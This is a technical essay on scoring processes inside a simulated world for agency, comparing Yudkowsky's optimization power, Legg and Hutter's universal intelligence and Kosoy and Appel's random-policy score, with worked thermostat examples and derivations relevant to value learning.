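# Scoring Parts of a World for Agency: Universal Intelligence, Bits of Optimization and Comparison with Random Policies

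## What does it mean to score part of a world for agency?

A world program is a computer program that simulates a world step by step from a starting state and a set of laws. A detailed enough one would contain thermostats, people, rocks and computers playing chess, but no list of them. It holds a state, such as a very long string of numbers, and a rule for turning each state into the next. Neither separates a person from the chair she is sitting on or records that only the person has goals. An agency score is an attempt to recover that information by calculation. It is a number for how strongly one process inside the world, called the candidate, behaves like an agent, which is roughly something whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. The same calculation often yields a guess at the goal.

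Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates at every tick. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has any, so applying it requires knowing who has preferences and what they are. Game theorists start with a list of players and their utilities, but the grid comes with no such list, so Oesterheld treats every pattern of cells as a possible holder of preferences. For each conceivable goal, he asks how likely someone with that goal would have been to choose this pattern. A pattern gets little credit for a goal that most other patterns would serve equally well. For example, entropy rises with or without a given organism, so we shouldn't conclude that the organism wants entropy. He also gives a low prior probability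 to goals so intricate that they fit only the pattern in question.

Thermostats show why one might want a number rather than a yes or no. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report a long-running disagreement over whether thermostats are agents or only behave as if they were. The disagreement continues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which argues that a thermostat is not an agent because it merely compares the temperature with a setpoint and never weighs what the situation means. A score based only on behaviour cannot answer that objection, which concerns what goes on inside the device, but it can still place the thermostat somewhere between the rock and the person.

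### Modelling the world first, finding the people second

The question matters in practice for value learning, the branch of AI safety research that tries to have a machine learn what people want, because nobody can write it down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI needs those values to behave ethically. Hibbard proposes two stages. The first system only learns a model of the world, and it observes people through a large number of separate agents, each interacting with one person. The second system acts, and it takes its utility function from the people in the model. It has a simulated version of each person rate a stretch of experience between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. Because the designers can supply the list of people, Hibbard's method doesn't have to search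 the model for agents.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) drops the list. The developers train a world model purely for predictive accuracy. Alongside it they run an "Agentometer" and a recognition program, which together estimate the policy of the operator (the one human the system should serve). A "Utiliscope" turns that estimate into probabilities over the operator's possible utility functions, and a search module then looks for actions whose predicted results rate highly under the inferred utility function. The scheme depends on the Agentometer, which is an agency score. The paper concedes that it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations running in a neural-network world model.

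### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, where an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this set-up with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is right.

A *history* is the record of everything so far, such as "guessed 1, saw two heads, won nothing; guessed 1, saw one head, won a dollar". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history, including those that never occur. Examples are always guessing 1, keeping count and switching to 2 if heads come up too often, and picking each guess at random. An *environment* is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation for every history. With fair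 coins, exactly one head comes up half the time no matter what the player has done.

A *utility function*, written U, assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Total winnings is one utility function for the coin player. Another is the number of heads that turn up, and every policy does equally well on it because guesses don't affect how coins land.

The *environment prior*, written ζ, gives the probability of each possible environment before any observation. For example, it might assign 0.9 to fair coins and 0.1 to coins with heads on both sides. Under that prior, "always guess 1" looks like a good policy, but "always guess 2" looks better if the two probabilities are swapped.

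Many authors want a prior that favours simple environments, so they need a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg and Hutter contrast a string of a trillion zeros, which a short loop can print, with a long irregular string, which in general no short program can print. Program length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) on which the programs run. If the machine has a built-in instruction for printing the digits of π, the shortest program for π is shorter than on a machine without one. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one, and Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. Even a small constant can matter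 for short objects, since fifty bits is five times the length of a ten-bit string. No general procedure can compute K, so in practice people approximate it.

All of this assumes, as most scores do, that someone has already drawn a line between the agent and its environment. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object that this line is not a clearly well-defined property of the physical universe. The laws of physics describe something like a quantum state, and getting from there to, say, the pixel values in a robot's camera requires extra "bridge rules". Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the related objection that earlier measures of intelligence, including Legg's, describe an agent that deals with an external world, whereas a real agent's environment computes the agent and can modify it.

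### Three choices behind every score

Before any calculation starts, someone has to choose a goal, because behaviour is only successful or unsuccessful at something.

Someone also has to choose a set of environments and decide how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A test on standard chess alone could therefore rank the two differently from a test on many variants.

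The third choice is a *baseline* ξ, a reference policy or a probability distribution over policies with which to compare the candidate. In the coin game with fair coins, "always guess 1" wins half the rounds. This is a good result, because a player who guesses at random wins a third of them and nobody can do better than half.

Three families of score handle these choices differently. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines optimization power as how improbable it is, in bits, that an outcome at least as preferred as the actual one would arise without optimization. The random-policy score, from Kosoy and Appel, measures how rarely a baseline policy does at least as well as the candidate on a given utility function, also in bits. Universal intelligence, from Legg and Hutter, sums a candidate's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

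A definition can leave one of the choices implicit. Universal intelligence does not specify a goal separately, because each environment provides its own rewards, and it does not compare the candidate with any other policy.

### What a high number might mean

The most direct way to read such a score is as a measure of competence, or how well the process brings about a given result. Competence differs from goal-directedness, which is whether the process aims at that result. For example, a beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster is less competent but may be trying just as hard to win.

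MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build their measure around this difference. For a given utility function, they model each attainable level of success as the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then measure how accurately the best-fitting of these models predicts what the system does. A system that pursues the goal steadily but with mediocre results can get a positive score, and so can one that reliably achieves the worst possible result. They acknowledge that one might prefer to give the latter a negative score.

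Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures based on behaviour fail to separate wanting something from being able to get it. They begin with a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. If the mouse is replaced with a stone that craves cheese, the best available behaviour is again the same as random behaviour, because the stone cannot move. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial reply, since their measure gives a system zero goal-directedness towards any utility function it cannot affect, and so gives the stone zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that when nothing a system does matters, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so it does not show that the system lacks the desire.

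Everitt and colleagues propose a more promising repair. They first test what a system can do in controlled conditions, then compare its behaviour with the best that those capabilities allow. This requires a system that we can test this way. A process found inside a world model might qualify, if we can run the model with the process's surroundings changed.

On the remaining reading, the score is a fact about descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and a score could measure how much that stance helps. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, work through three of Dennett's examples. The stance doesn't help with a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the parabola and Newton's laws give it directly. A thermostat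 is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The stance clearly helps with the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of it is an enormous table of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" fits in a line. Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation by giving "agent" and "device" equal prior probability and updating on the observed behaviour with Bayes' rule.

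This reading requires a description in terms of goals to be useful, not merely to exist, since McGregor and colleagues show that every system admits one, possibly a trivial one. For example, if the supposed goal comes about whatever the system does, then anything the system does is optimal. Yudkowsky gives a test for usefulness. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens, and there should be no equally good description that leaves out the wanting. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" already covers everything that "it wants to land heads" would.

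Whether a description is economical depends partly on who is describing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the choice of goal, environments and baseline affects the ranking. The choice matters little if every reasonable option puts the person above the thermostat and the thermostat above the rock. If the order changes from one reasonable option to another, the score depends more on who chose the option than on the candidate being scored.

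### A room with ten signals

A very small world lets one check this by hand. A room sends ten signals, one after another, and always the same ten:

0110100011

A signal of 1 means "too cold" and 0 means "warm enough". After each signal, a candidate answers with one bit, 1 for heater on and 0 for heater off. The answers do not affect later signals. Ten one-bit answers make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible behaviours.

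There are four candidates. The follower repeats each signal and so matches all ten. The faulty follower gets the third and eighth signals wrong and matches the other eight. The constant process outputs 0 whatever the room does, and the last candidate plays back a fixed arbitrary string, 1100101110.

The room example uses three utility functions. Comfort is the number of answers that match the signal, Zeros is the number of 0s in the output, and Copy is 1 for one exact string and 0 for the other 1,023. Any of the 1,024 strings could have its own Copy function, and the table uses the one for the arbitrary string.

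| Candidate | Output | Comfort | Zeros | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0110100011 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty follower | 0100100111 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Constant process | 0000000000 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Arbitrary string | 1100101110 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The values in the table are utilities, not yet agency scores. Each candidate except the faulty follower has the highest utility under one of the three functions, so the table alone is not enough to determine which one is the agent.

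The room avoids two difficulties that a real world program would present. The border between room and candidate is given in advance, and the signal sequence is fixed, so a whole policy reduces to ten bits of output. If the room could send any sequence of ten signals, a deterministic candidate would need an answer for each of the 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible signal histories, which makes 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies. A single sequence shows a policy's answers to only ten of those histories. A recording that plays 0110100011 regardless of the temperature would therefore look exactly like the follower here, and we could only distinguish them in a room with different signals.

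## How is optimization measured in bits?

Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and may include ties, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure gives each a weight of one. The score in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of the total weight that belongs to outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that happened.

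Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a process brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as that one, a share of 1/4, so the process has an optimization power of 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these shares quickly become tiny. For example, one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

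In the room with ten signals, an outcome is one of the 1,024 possible strings of answers. If we rank them by Comfort, the follower's string ranks above all the others, so the follower scores 10 bits. The faulty follower has eight matches, and 56 of the 1,024 strings have at least eight, so it scores 4.2 bits. The constant process has five matches and scores 0.7 bits, since most strings have at least five.

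Counting strings this way treats them all as equally likely. The more general version uses a default distribution p, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of the optimizer:

OP(x) = −log₂ p(an outcome at least as good as x)

If the best of the eight outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, bringing it about scores only 1 bit. Determining p is often hard because one has to imagine the world without the optimizer but otherwise unchanged.

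An action can usually lead to any of several outcomes, so its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each is given the action. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, an action with an even chance of the best (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) scores 2 bits, the same as an action certain to produce the second best.

### What the bits leave out

Scores add up across independent tasks. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* finds this strange, because a machine that earns 3 bits per puzzle gets 6 bits for solving two without being any better at puzzles. The commenter suggests separating the optimization a system exerts on one occasion from the amount one would expect it to exert. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes the work of the chess computer Deep Blue's programmers, which they did once, from the work of the machine, which has to find good moves in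 every game.

A high score also doesn't mean that the task was difficult. Another commenter compares two tasks that each require writing ten million bits. If no two neighbouring bits may be equal, only two strings qualify, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits. If the bits must form a pleasant song as an MP3 file, far more strings qualify and the score is lower. Yet a few lines of code can produce the alternating string, while the song takes a composer. Yudkowsky replies that the alternating string seems easy because a person immediately sees the short program that produces it. Someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder to produce than the song.

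That reply is fair, but it means the score shouldn't be treated as a measure of intelligence. In a third commenter's example, a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. Conversely, a very capable AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, however much effort it puts into making sure.

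### Inferring the goal from the same evidence

So far, the preference ordering has been given. If someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a random-looking string, a mind that wanted exactly that string would have achieved 30 bits of optimization. Without a given ordering, we need a reason not to conclude that there was such a mind.

Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal shorten the total description rules this out. Spelling out the string as the mind's goal takes 30 bits, as many as describing the flips directly. The Copy functions in the room have the same problem, since each one accounts for ten bits of output and takes about ten bits to specify.

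If we don't know in advance whether there is an optimizer, what it wants or how powerful it is, we have to use some of the evidence to infer each of these. The inferences must then save more bits in predicting everything else than we used to make them. Yudkowsky calls the surplus "an epistemic profit". For the faulty follower, "it tracks the temperature" is a short description of a goal, but it doesn't specify which two signals the process will get wrong. There are 45 ways to choose two signals out of ten, so identifying them takes about 5.5 more bits. That leaves at most 4.5 of the original ten bits to cover the goal, the error rate and the assumption that there is a thermostat at all, so one ten-signal run is probably too little evidence.

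Even a goal that improves our predictions may be unnecessary, as with the coin that always lands heads. Describing a system by its goals works better than describing its mechanism when we can predict the result but not the intermediate steps. If people keep opening and closing windows, for instance, it may be very hard to predict when a heater will switch on but easy to predict that the room will stay near 20 degrees. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention what the person wanted.

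### The p-value objection

Yudkowsky also claims that his measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, so that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter objects that this repeats the mistake behind p-values. A p-value is the probability, if only chance is at work, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Bayes' rule instead uses the probability of the observed result itself with an optimizer, divided by its probability without one. In the commenter's example, we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

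In the room example, random answers match exactly eight of the ten signals 4.4% of the time. A thermostat that gets each signal wrong 20% of the time would match exactly eight 30% of the time, so the faulty follower's output is about 7 times as likely from this thermostat as from random answers. But a thermostat with a 1% error rate would match exactly eight only 0.4% of the time, so the same output is about 11 times as likely from random answers as from that thermostat. The optimization power is 4.2 bits in both cases.

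The measure would only partly work even if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits, though the commenter allows that it might work in that case. Suppose outcomes form a continuous ranking and an optimizer is equally likely to land in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100. A result between 10 and 11 bits then has a probability of 1/100 with an optimizer and 1/2,048 without one, so the odds favour the optimizer by about 20 to 1. Each further bit doubles the odds, as Yudkowsky would want, but they start much lower than the tail probability suggests. A result below 6 bits would count against the optimizer.

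I think the objection is correct about the score as evidence, but the score still describes how small a target the process hit.

### Bringing in utilities

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 100. An action that gets 2 for certain has an expected utility of 2 and scores 1 bit, because half the outcomes are at least that good. An action with a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise 0 has an expected utility of 10. It scores only 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 bits, because an outcome of 100 scores 2 bits and an outcome of 0 scores 0. Both actions have positive scores even though they are worse than doing nothing, since the default distribution has an expected utility of 25.75.

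In 2023 the alignment researchers Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that takes utilities into account. One idea was to replace the share of probability with a share of expected utility, with utility measured from the worst outcome. They dropped it because the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. In the four-outcome example, the outcome with utility 100 scores only 0.04 bits, because it already supplies almost all of the default expected utility. Adding an impossible fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000,000 raises the score to nearly 2 bits.

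They then wrote down six formal requirements for a measure that takes the default distribution, the distribution an action produces and a utility function:

| Requirement | Meaning | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | No | Yes |
| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
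| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores 0 | No | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility always scores higher | No | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | A lottery between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes | No |

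The two invariance requirements come from how decision theorists define utility. Utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 100 represent the same preferences as 5, 7, 9 and 205, so a measure of optimization shouldn't distinguish between them.

Yudkowsky's measure passes both, because it depends only on the ranking. It fails continuity because ties change the score. An outcome worth 100 scores 2 bits if the next-best outcome is worth 99.99, but 1 bit if the next-best is also worth 100. The measure fails the zero requirement because only an action that is certain to produce the worst outcome scores 0. The two actions above show why it fails strict monotonicity.

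Unfortunately, a measure that meets all six requirements turns out to be expected utility in different units. Convex-linearity means that an action's score must be the average of some score for each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that these outcome scores, when averaged, must put actions in the same order as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on utility functions, two functions that order all lotteries identically can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The outcome scores are therefore just the original utilities, rescaled and shifted. The zero requirement fixes the shift, and we are left with:

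score = (expected utility of the action − default expected utility) ÷ scale

The scale can depend on the preferences and the default distribution, but not on the action. The two invariance requirements ensure that it grows and shrinks with the units of utility. (This assumes that the utility function is not the same for every outcome.) If we use the gap between the best and worst outcomes as the scale, getting 2 for certain has a score of −0.24 and the gamble has a score of −0.16. These scores have the right signs and order, but they add no information beyond the expected utilities.

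MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for a measure more like Shannon's information, which revealed things about probability that are hard to see from probabilities alone. They also informally required the measure to be interesting and not weird, and they take the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet this seventh requirement along with the other six. They don't claim to have ruled out such a measure, because a cleverly chosen scale might still be interesting.

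One could also reject some of the requirements. If the score is meant to reflect how hard a result is to achieve, strict monotonicity looks wrong, because a difficult bank robbery may bring in less money than an ordinary job. The same objection applies to the zero requirement.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements. It measures the smallest shift in the default distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high as the action's. Any change the action makes to the world beyond that doesn't count.

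The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). This is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q. If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest divergence from the default distribution to any distribution with at least the action's expected utility. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest divergence from the action's distribution to any distribution with at least the default's expected utility.

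Suppose an action in the four-outcome example gives an even chance of 100 and 0, for an expected utility of 50. Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1 bit. The smallest change in probabilities that reaches 50 is to raise the probability of 100 from 25% to about 49.5% and split the rest almost evenly among the other three outcomes, which gives a score of 0.18 bits. The action also made the outcomes worth 1 and 2 impossible, but this doesn't add to the score because it didn't help reach 50. Under this measure, the two earlier actions have negative scores, −0.40 for the certain 2 and −0.11 for the gamble.

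Without convex-linearity, outcomes no longer have individual scores that average to the action's score. After seeing the outcome worth 100, one can't say how many bits it represents. The formula also oddly gives an infinite score to an action that guarantees 100, because the action rules out outcomes that have a 75% probability by default. Swapping p and p′ in the divergence would reduce that score to 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's figure.

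### Utility as description length

Another way to convert utilities to bits is to treat them as code lengths. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) starts from the fact that an efficient code uses short descriptions for probable things. Imagine a code designed for a world that probably has a house on a certain plot. A finished house on the plot has a shorter description in this code than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

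Wentworth shows that any utility function U over finitely many outcomes can be turned into a code that gives each outcome a length in bits. Each outcome x is assigned a probability q(x) proportional to 2^(αU(x)), where α is any positive number. The code length of x is then −αU(x) plus a constant, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length. The expected code length is the sum of the world's entropy and the world's KL divergence from q. Wentworth interprets minimizing this sum as making the world both more predictable and more like a particular model.

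The number of bits depends on α, which is arbitrary. In the four-outcome example, moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 100 bits if α is 1 but only 1 bit if α is 0.01, even though the preferences are the same. johnswentworth acknowledges that each utility function has a whole family of codes. The "bits" are therefore units of utility, and they don't provide a common scale for comparing different optimizers.

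An exchange in the comments illustrates the difference. A commenter describes a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, in which someone dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Satisfying this person narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, which the commenter thinks hardly counts as compression. Wentworth replies that the change should be small because the target is so easy to hit, and that compression gives a meaning to "large" and "small" changes that utility alone lacks. His reply holds for the 0.42-bit reduction, but that is the figure Yudkowsky's measure gives if all states are equally likely. In Wentworth's code, if the utilities are 0 and 1, the saving is α bits, and we are free to choose α.

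### Orderings without utilities

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimization, concludes that optimization should be defined without utilities. He defines it as a system's state moving up an ordering over time. A ball rolling to the bottom of a crater is a weak example, with lower positions ranking higher in the ordering. In his view, agents are a special kind of optimizer, and they need utility functions because they choose between actions with uncertain results.

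In 2012, Altair had tried a measure based on the rate of change of expected utility relative to its current size. Adding the same constant to every utility changes this measure. A rise from 10 to 20 is a 100% improvement, but if we add 90 to every utility, it becomes a rise from 100 to 110, or 10%.

His later version applies Yudkowsky's formula to two states and takes the difference. With eight equally likely states, moving from the fifth best to the second best scores log₂(5/8 ÷ 2/8) ≈ 1.3 bits. Staying in the same state scores 0, and moving down the ranking scores a negative number. This avoids a quirk of the original measure, which gives even a median outcome about 1 bit.

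Altair's position seems reasonable for a known sequence of states, but it doesn't help much with gambles, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which of two lotteries is better. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who knows the utility function could instead score plans by how improbably high their expected utility is compared with that of other possible plans. The 10% chance of 100 could then never score below the certain 2, because any plan that does at least as well as the gamble also does at least as well as the certain 2.

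## How does comparison with random policies score a program?

Optimization power, applied to a single outcome, gives credit for luck. Suppose someone plays ten rounds of the coin game with fair coins and always guesses 2. By a fluke, both coins land heads every time and she wins all ten rounds. A player who guesses at random would do this with a probability of 1 in 3¹⁰, so her result is worth 15.8 bits. Yet nobody can play worse than she did, because two heads come up only a quarter of the time. (Always guessing 0 is equally bad.)

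Kosoy and Appel's random-policy score avoids this by comparing policies by their expected utility instead of comparing outcomes. "Always guess 2" gets 0 bits even if the player wins, because every policy has expected winnings at least as high as it does.

### The definition

Kosoy and Appel call their score "physicalist intelligence". Rewritten for utilities and measured in bits, it is

g(G | ξ; ζ, U) = −log₂ Pr[U(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≥ U(⌜G⌝, G∗, ζ)]

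where π is a random draw from the baseline ξ. The probability in the formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the candidate.

The candidate G is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. G∗ is the policy that the program implements. Two thermostats with completely different code have the same G∗ if they return the same action for every history. The prior ζ covers hypotheses about the whole universe, including what its programs output, and not just environments outside an agent. U(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) is the expected utility, given ζ, if the program followed the policy π.

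⌜G⌝ stands for the program's source code. It appears on both sides of the inequality because the comparison changes only the policy and keeps the program's place in the world fixed. Including the code also allows for selfish goals. Unlike "maximize Alice's happiness", "maximize my own happiness" means something different for each program, so the utility function has to refer to that program's code.

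The comparison substitutes one policy for another only in histories that the program really went through, where the world ran it at every earlier step and it gave the recorded answers. Kosoy explains why in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone could run the program with false memories, such as a record of actions it would never have taken. If the score counted what the program does in that state, the program could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn anything.

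The "expected utility" in the original is also a worst case, because Kosoy and Appel represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions and judge a policy by the distribution that is worst for it. The examples here need only a set with one distribution, which gives ordinary expected utility.

Kosoy and Appel write the definition with a loss function, where lower is better, so their inequality is ≤ instead of ≥. Kosoy tells Filan that this is only a more convenient notation. But combining utilities with ≤ would reverse the scores, giving 0 bits to a thermostat that matches all ten signals and 10 bits to one that gets all ten wrong.

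### Scores for the four candidates

In the room with ten signals, a uniform baseline gives each of the 1,024 possible behaviours the same probability, so we can find g by counting how many do at least as well as the candidate.

| Candidate | g on Comfort | g on Zeros | g on its own Copy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 10 | 0.68 | 10 |
| Faulty follower | 4.19 | 0.68 | 10 |
| Constant process | 0.68 | 10 | 10 |
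| Arbitrary string | 0.68 | 0.27 | 10 |

With a fixed signal sequence, a policy amounts to one string of answers, so the Comfort scores equal the optimization power of the same outputs. The constant process scores only 0.68 bits on Comfort, because 638 of the 1,024 behaviours match at least five signals. It scores 10 bits on Zeros, because its behaviour is the only one with ten 0s.

Every candidate, including the arbitrary string, scores 10 bits on its own Copy function, so a score needs some penalty for goals tailored to the candidate.

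Optimization power and g can differ when the signals vary. Suppose a fair coin determines each signal, so ζ makes all 1,024 sequences equally likely. A policy now has to specify an answer for each of 2,046 histories. Only one of the 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies gives the matching answer in all of them, so the follower scores 2,046 bits. A recording that always plays 0110100011 matches five signals on average. Random policies fall above and below five equally often, so the recording scores just under 1 bit. In the original room, the recording and the follower both scored 10 bits.

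A very small difference in utility can also change the score by many bits. For example, a thermostat might repeat every signal, except that it gives the wrong last answer after one particular sequence of ten. Its expected Comfort is less than 0.001 below the maximum, but its score drops from 2,046 bits to about 2,036, because 1,024 other policies make one such mistake or none and so do at least as well.

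### Inferring an unknown goal

So far, U has been given. Kosoy also has a rule for inferring it, which belongs to a proposal called PreDCA. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes PreDCA, under the newer name Physicalist Superimitation, as a way for an AI to learn its user's values and act on them. The rule is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G on U]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator favours goals with short descriptions, and the denominator favours goals on which the candidate is hard to beat. Dividing by the probability is the same as multiplying by 2^g, so Pr[U] is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)). The most probable goal is the one with the highest g − K(U). This maximum also serves as the candidate's overall agency score.

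To apply this to the room, we need description lengths. K can't be computed, so we invented values of 4 bits for Zeros, 6 for Comfort and 12 for any Copy function. The table shows g − K(U).

| Candidate | Comfort | Zeros | Its own Copy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 4.0 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Faulty follower | −1.8 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Constant process | −5.3 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Arbitrary string | −5.3 | −3.7 | −2.0 |

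If each candidate can have only one of these three goals, the follower's goal is Comfort with 98% probability. For the faulty follower, the probabilities are 45% for Comfort, 39% for its own Copy function and 16% for Zeros. The arbitrary string's best-fitting goal is its own Copy function, but the score is negative because the goal takes more bits to describe than it accounts for.

The rule looks like Bayes' rule and can be derived from it with an extra assumption. (This derivation and the others below are not Kosoy's.) Suppose an agent with goal U is drawn at random from the policies that reach some minimum standard on U. If the standard is "at least eight matches", which 56 behaviours meet, such an agent produces the faulty follower's output with probability 1/56, compared with 1/1,024 under the baseline. The output is therefore about 18 (2^4.19) times as likely from such an agent.

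We set the standard at eight only after seeing that the candidate got eight. A standard of five would have given a factor of 1.6, and a standard of nine would have ruled the faulty follower out. Kosoy's rule always uses the standard most favorable to the candidate. The p-value objection to Yudkowsky's measure therefore applies here too, which is a reason to treat the rule's probabilities as rough weights.

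A better argument for subtracting K(U) is that, with enough utility functions to choose from, any policy will do well on one of them by chance, so a fair score has to correct for the search. For a single utility function, the probability that a random policy scores at least n bits is at most 2^(−n). To reach g − K(U) ≥ k, the policy needs at least k + K(U) bits on U, which has a probability of at most 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(U)). The terms 2^(−K(U)) sum to at most 1 over all utility functions, provided that no program in the language is the beginning of another, which is the usual convention. So the probability that a random policy reaches g − K(U) ≥ k on at least one utility function is at most 2^(−k), no matter how many we try.

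In the room, therefore, at most one behaviour in 16 can reach 4 bits. With the invented lengths, only two of the 1,024 behaviours do, those of the follower and the constant process.

Oddly, the constant process scores higher than the follower, 6 bits to 4, even though it only leaves the heater off. This is partly because the uniform baseline makes ten 0s in a row as improbable as any other string of the same length.

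### A derivation: only the order of expected utilities matters

The definition of g uses utilities only to compare two policies. If we multiply U by a positive number a and add a constant b, a policy with expected utility E now has aE + b. This doesn't change the order of the policies, so the same random policies do at least as well as the candidate, and g stays the same. For example, if Comfort gave 7 points per match plus a bonus of 100, the faulty follower would still score 4.19 bits.

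The order here is of policies, not outcomes. In the earlier example with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 100, a 10% chance of 100 beats a certain 2. If we change the 100 to a 3, the outcomes keep their ranking, but the gamble is now worth only 0.3 and loses to the certain 2. This change leaves optimization power the same but can change g.

Changing the units of U doesn't affect g, but it does affect K(U). Multiplying U by 7 adds a few bits to its description, and multiplying it by a number with a million arbitrary digits adds millions. The best-fitting utility maximizes g − K(U), so it uses whichever units are simplest to describe. The free choice of units that made johnswentworth's code lengths arbitrary therefore causes no problem here.

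This derivation assumes ordinary expected utility. Kosoy and Appel also allow beliefs whose total weight is less than 1, and the total can vary with the policy. With these beliefs, multiplying utilities by a positive number still preserves the order of policies, but adding a constant can change it.

### A derivation: a simple policy cannot score high

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity baseline for ξ. Such a baseline gives a policy π a probability of at least 2^(−K(π) − c), where c is a constant that doesn't depend on π. The candidate's own policy always does at least as well as itself, so it is among the policies we count. The probability in the definition of g is then at least 2^(−K(G∗) − c), and taking logarithms gives

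g ≤ K(G∗) + c

The constant process can no longer get many bits for leaving the heater off, because "always answer 0" is a very short program. The follower loses most of its 2,046 bits in the room with random signals, since "repeat the last signal" is nearly as short.

The same argument applies to any other policy π′ that does at least as well as the candidate, so g ≤ K(π′) + c. A candidate therefore gets no credit for complexity that its goal doesn't require. For example, a million-line program that controls a heater no better than the follower does scores no higher than the follower on Comfort.

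Unfortunately, the bound also limits candidates that deserve a high score. "Try every policy and use the one with the highest expected utility for U and ζ" is a complete description of an optimal policy if the world is finite and ζ is computable. Its length is about K(U) + K(ζ), plus a constant for the search instructions. No candidate can do better than this policy, so g is at most K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant. Subtracting K(U) leaves

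g − K(U) ≤ K(ζ) + constant

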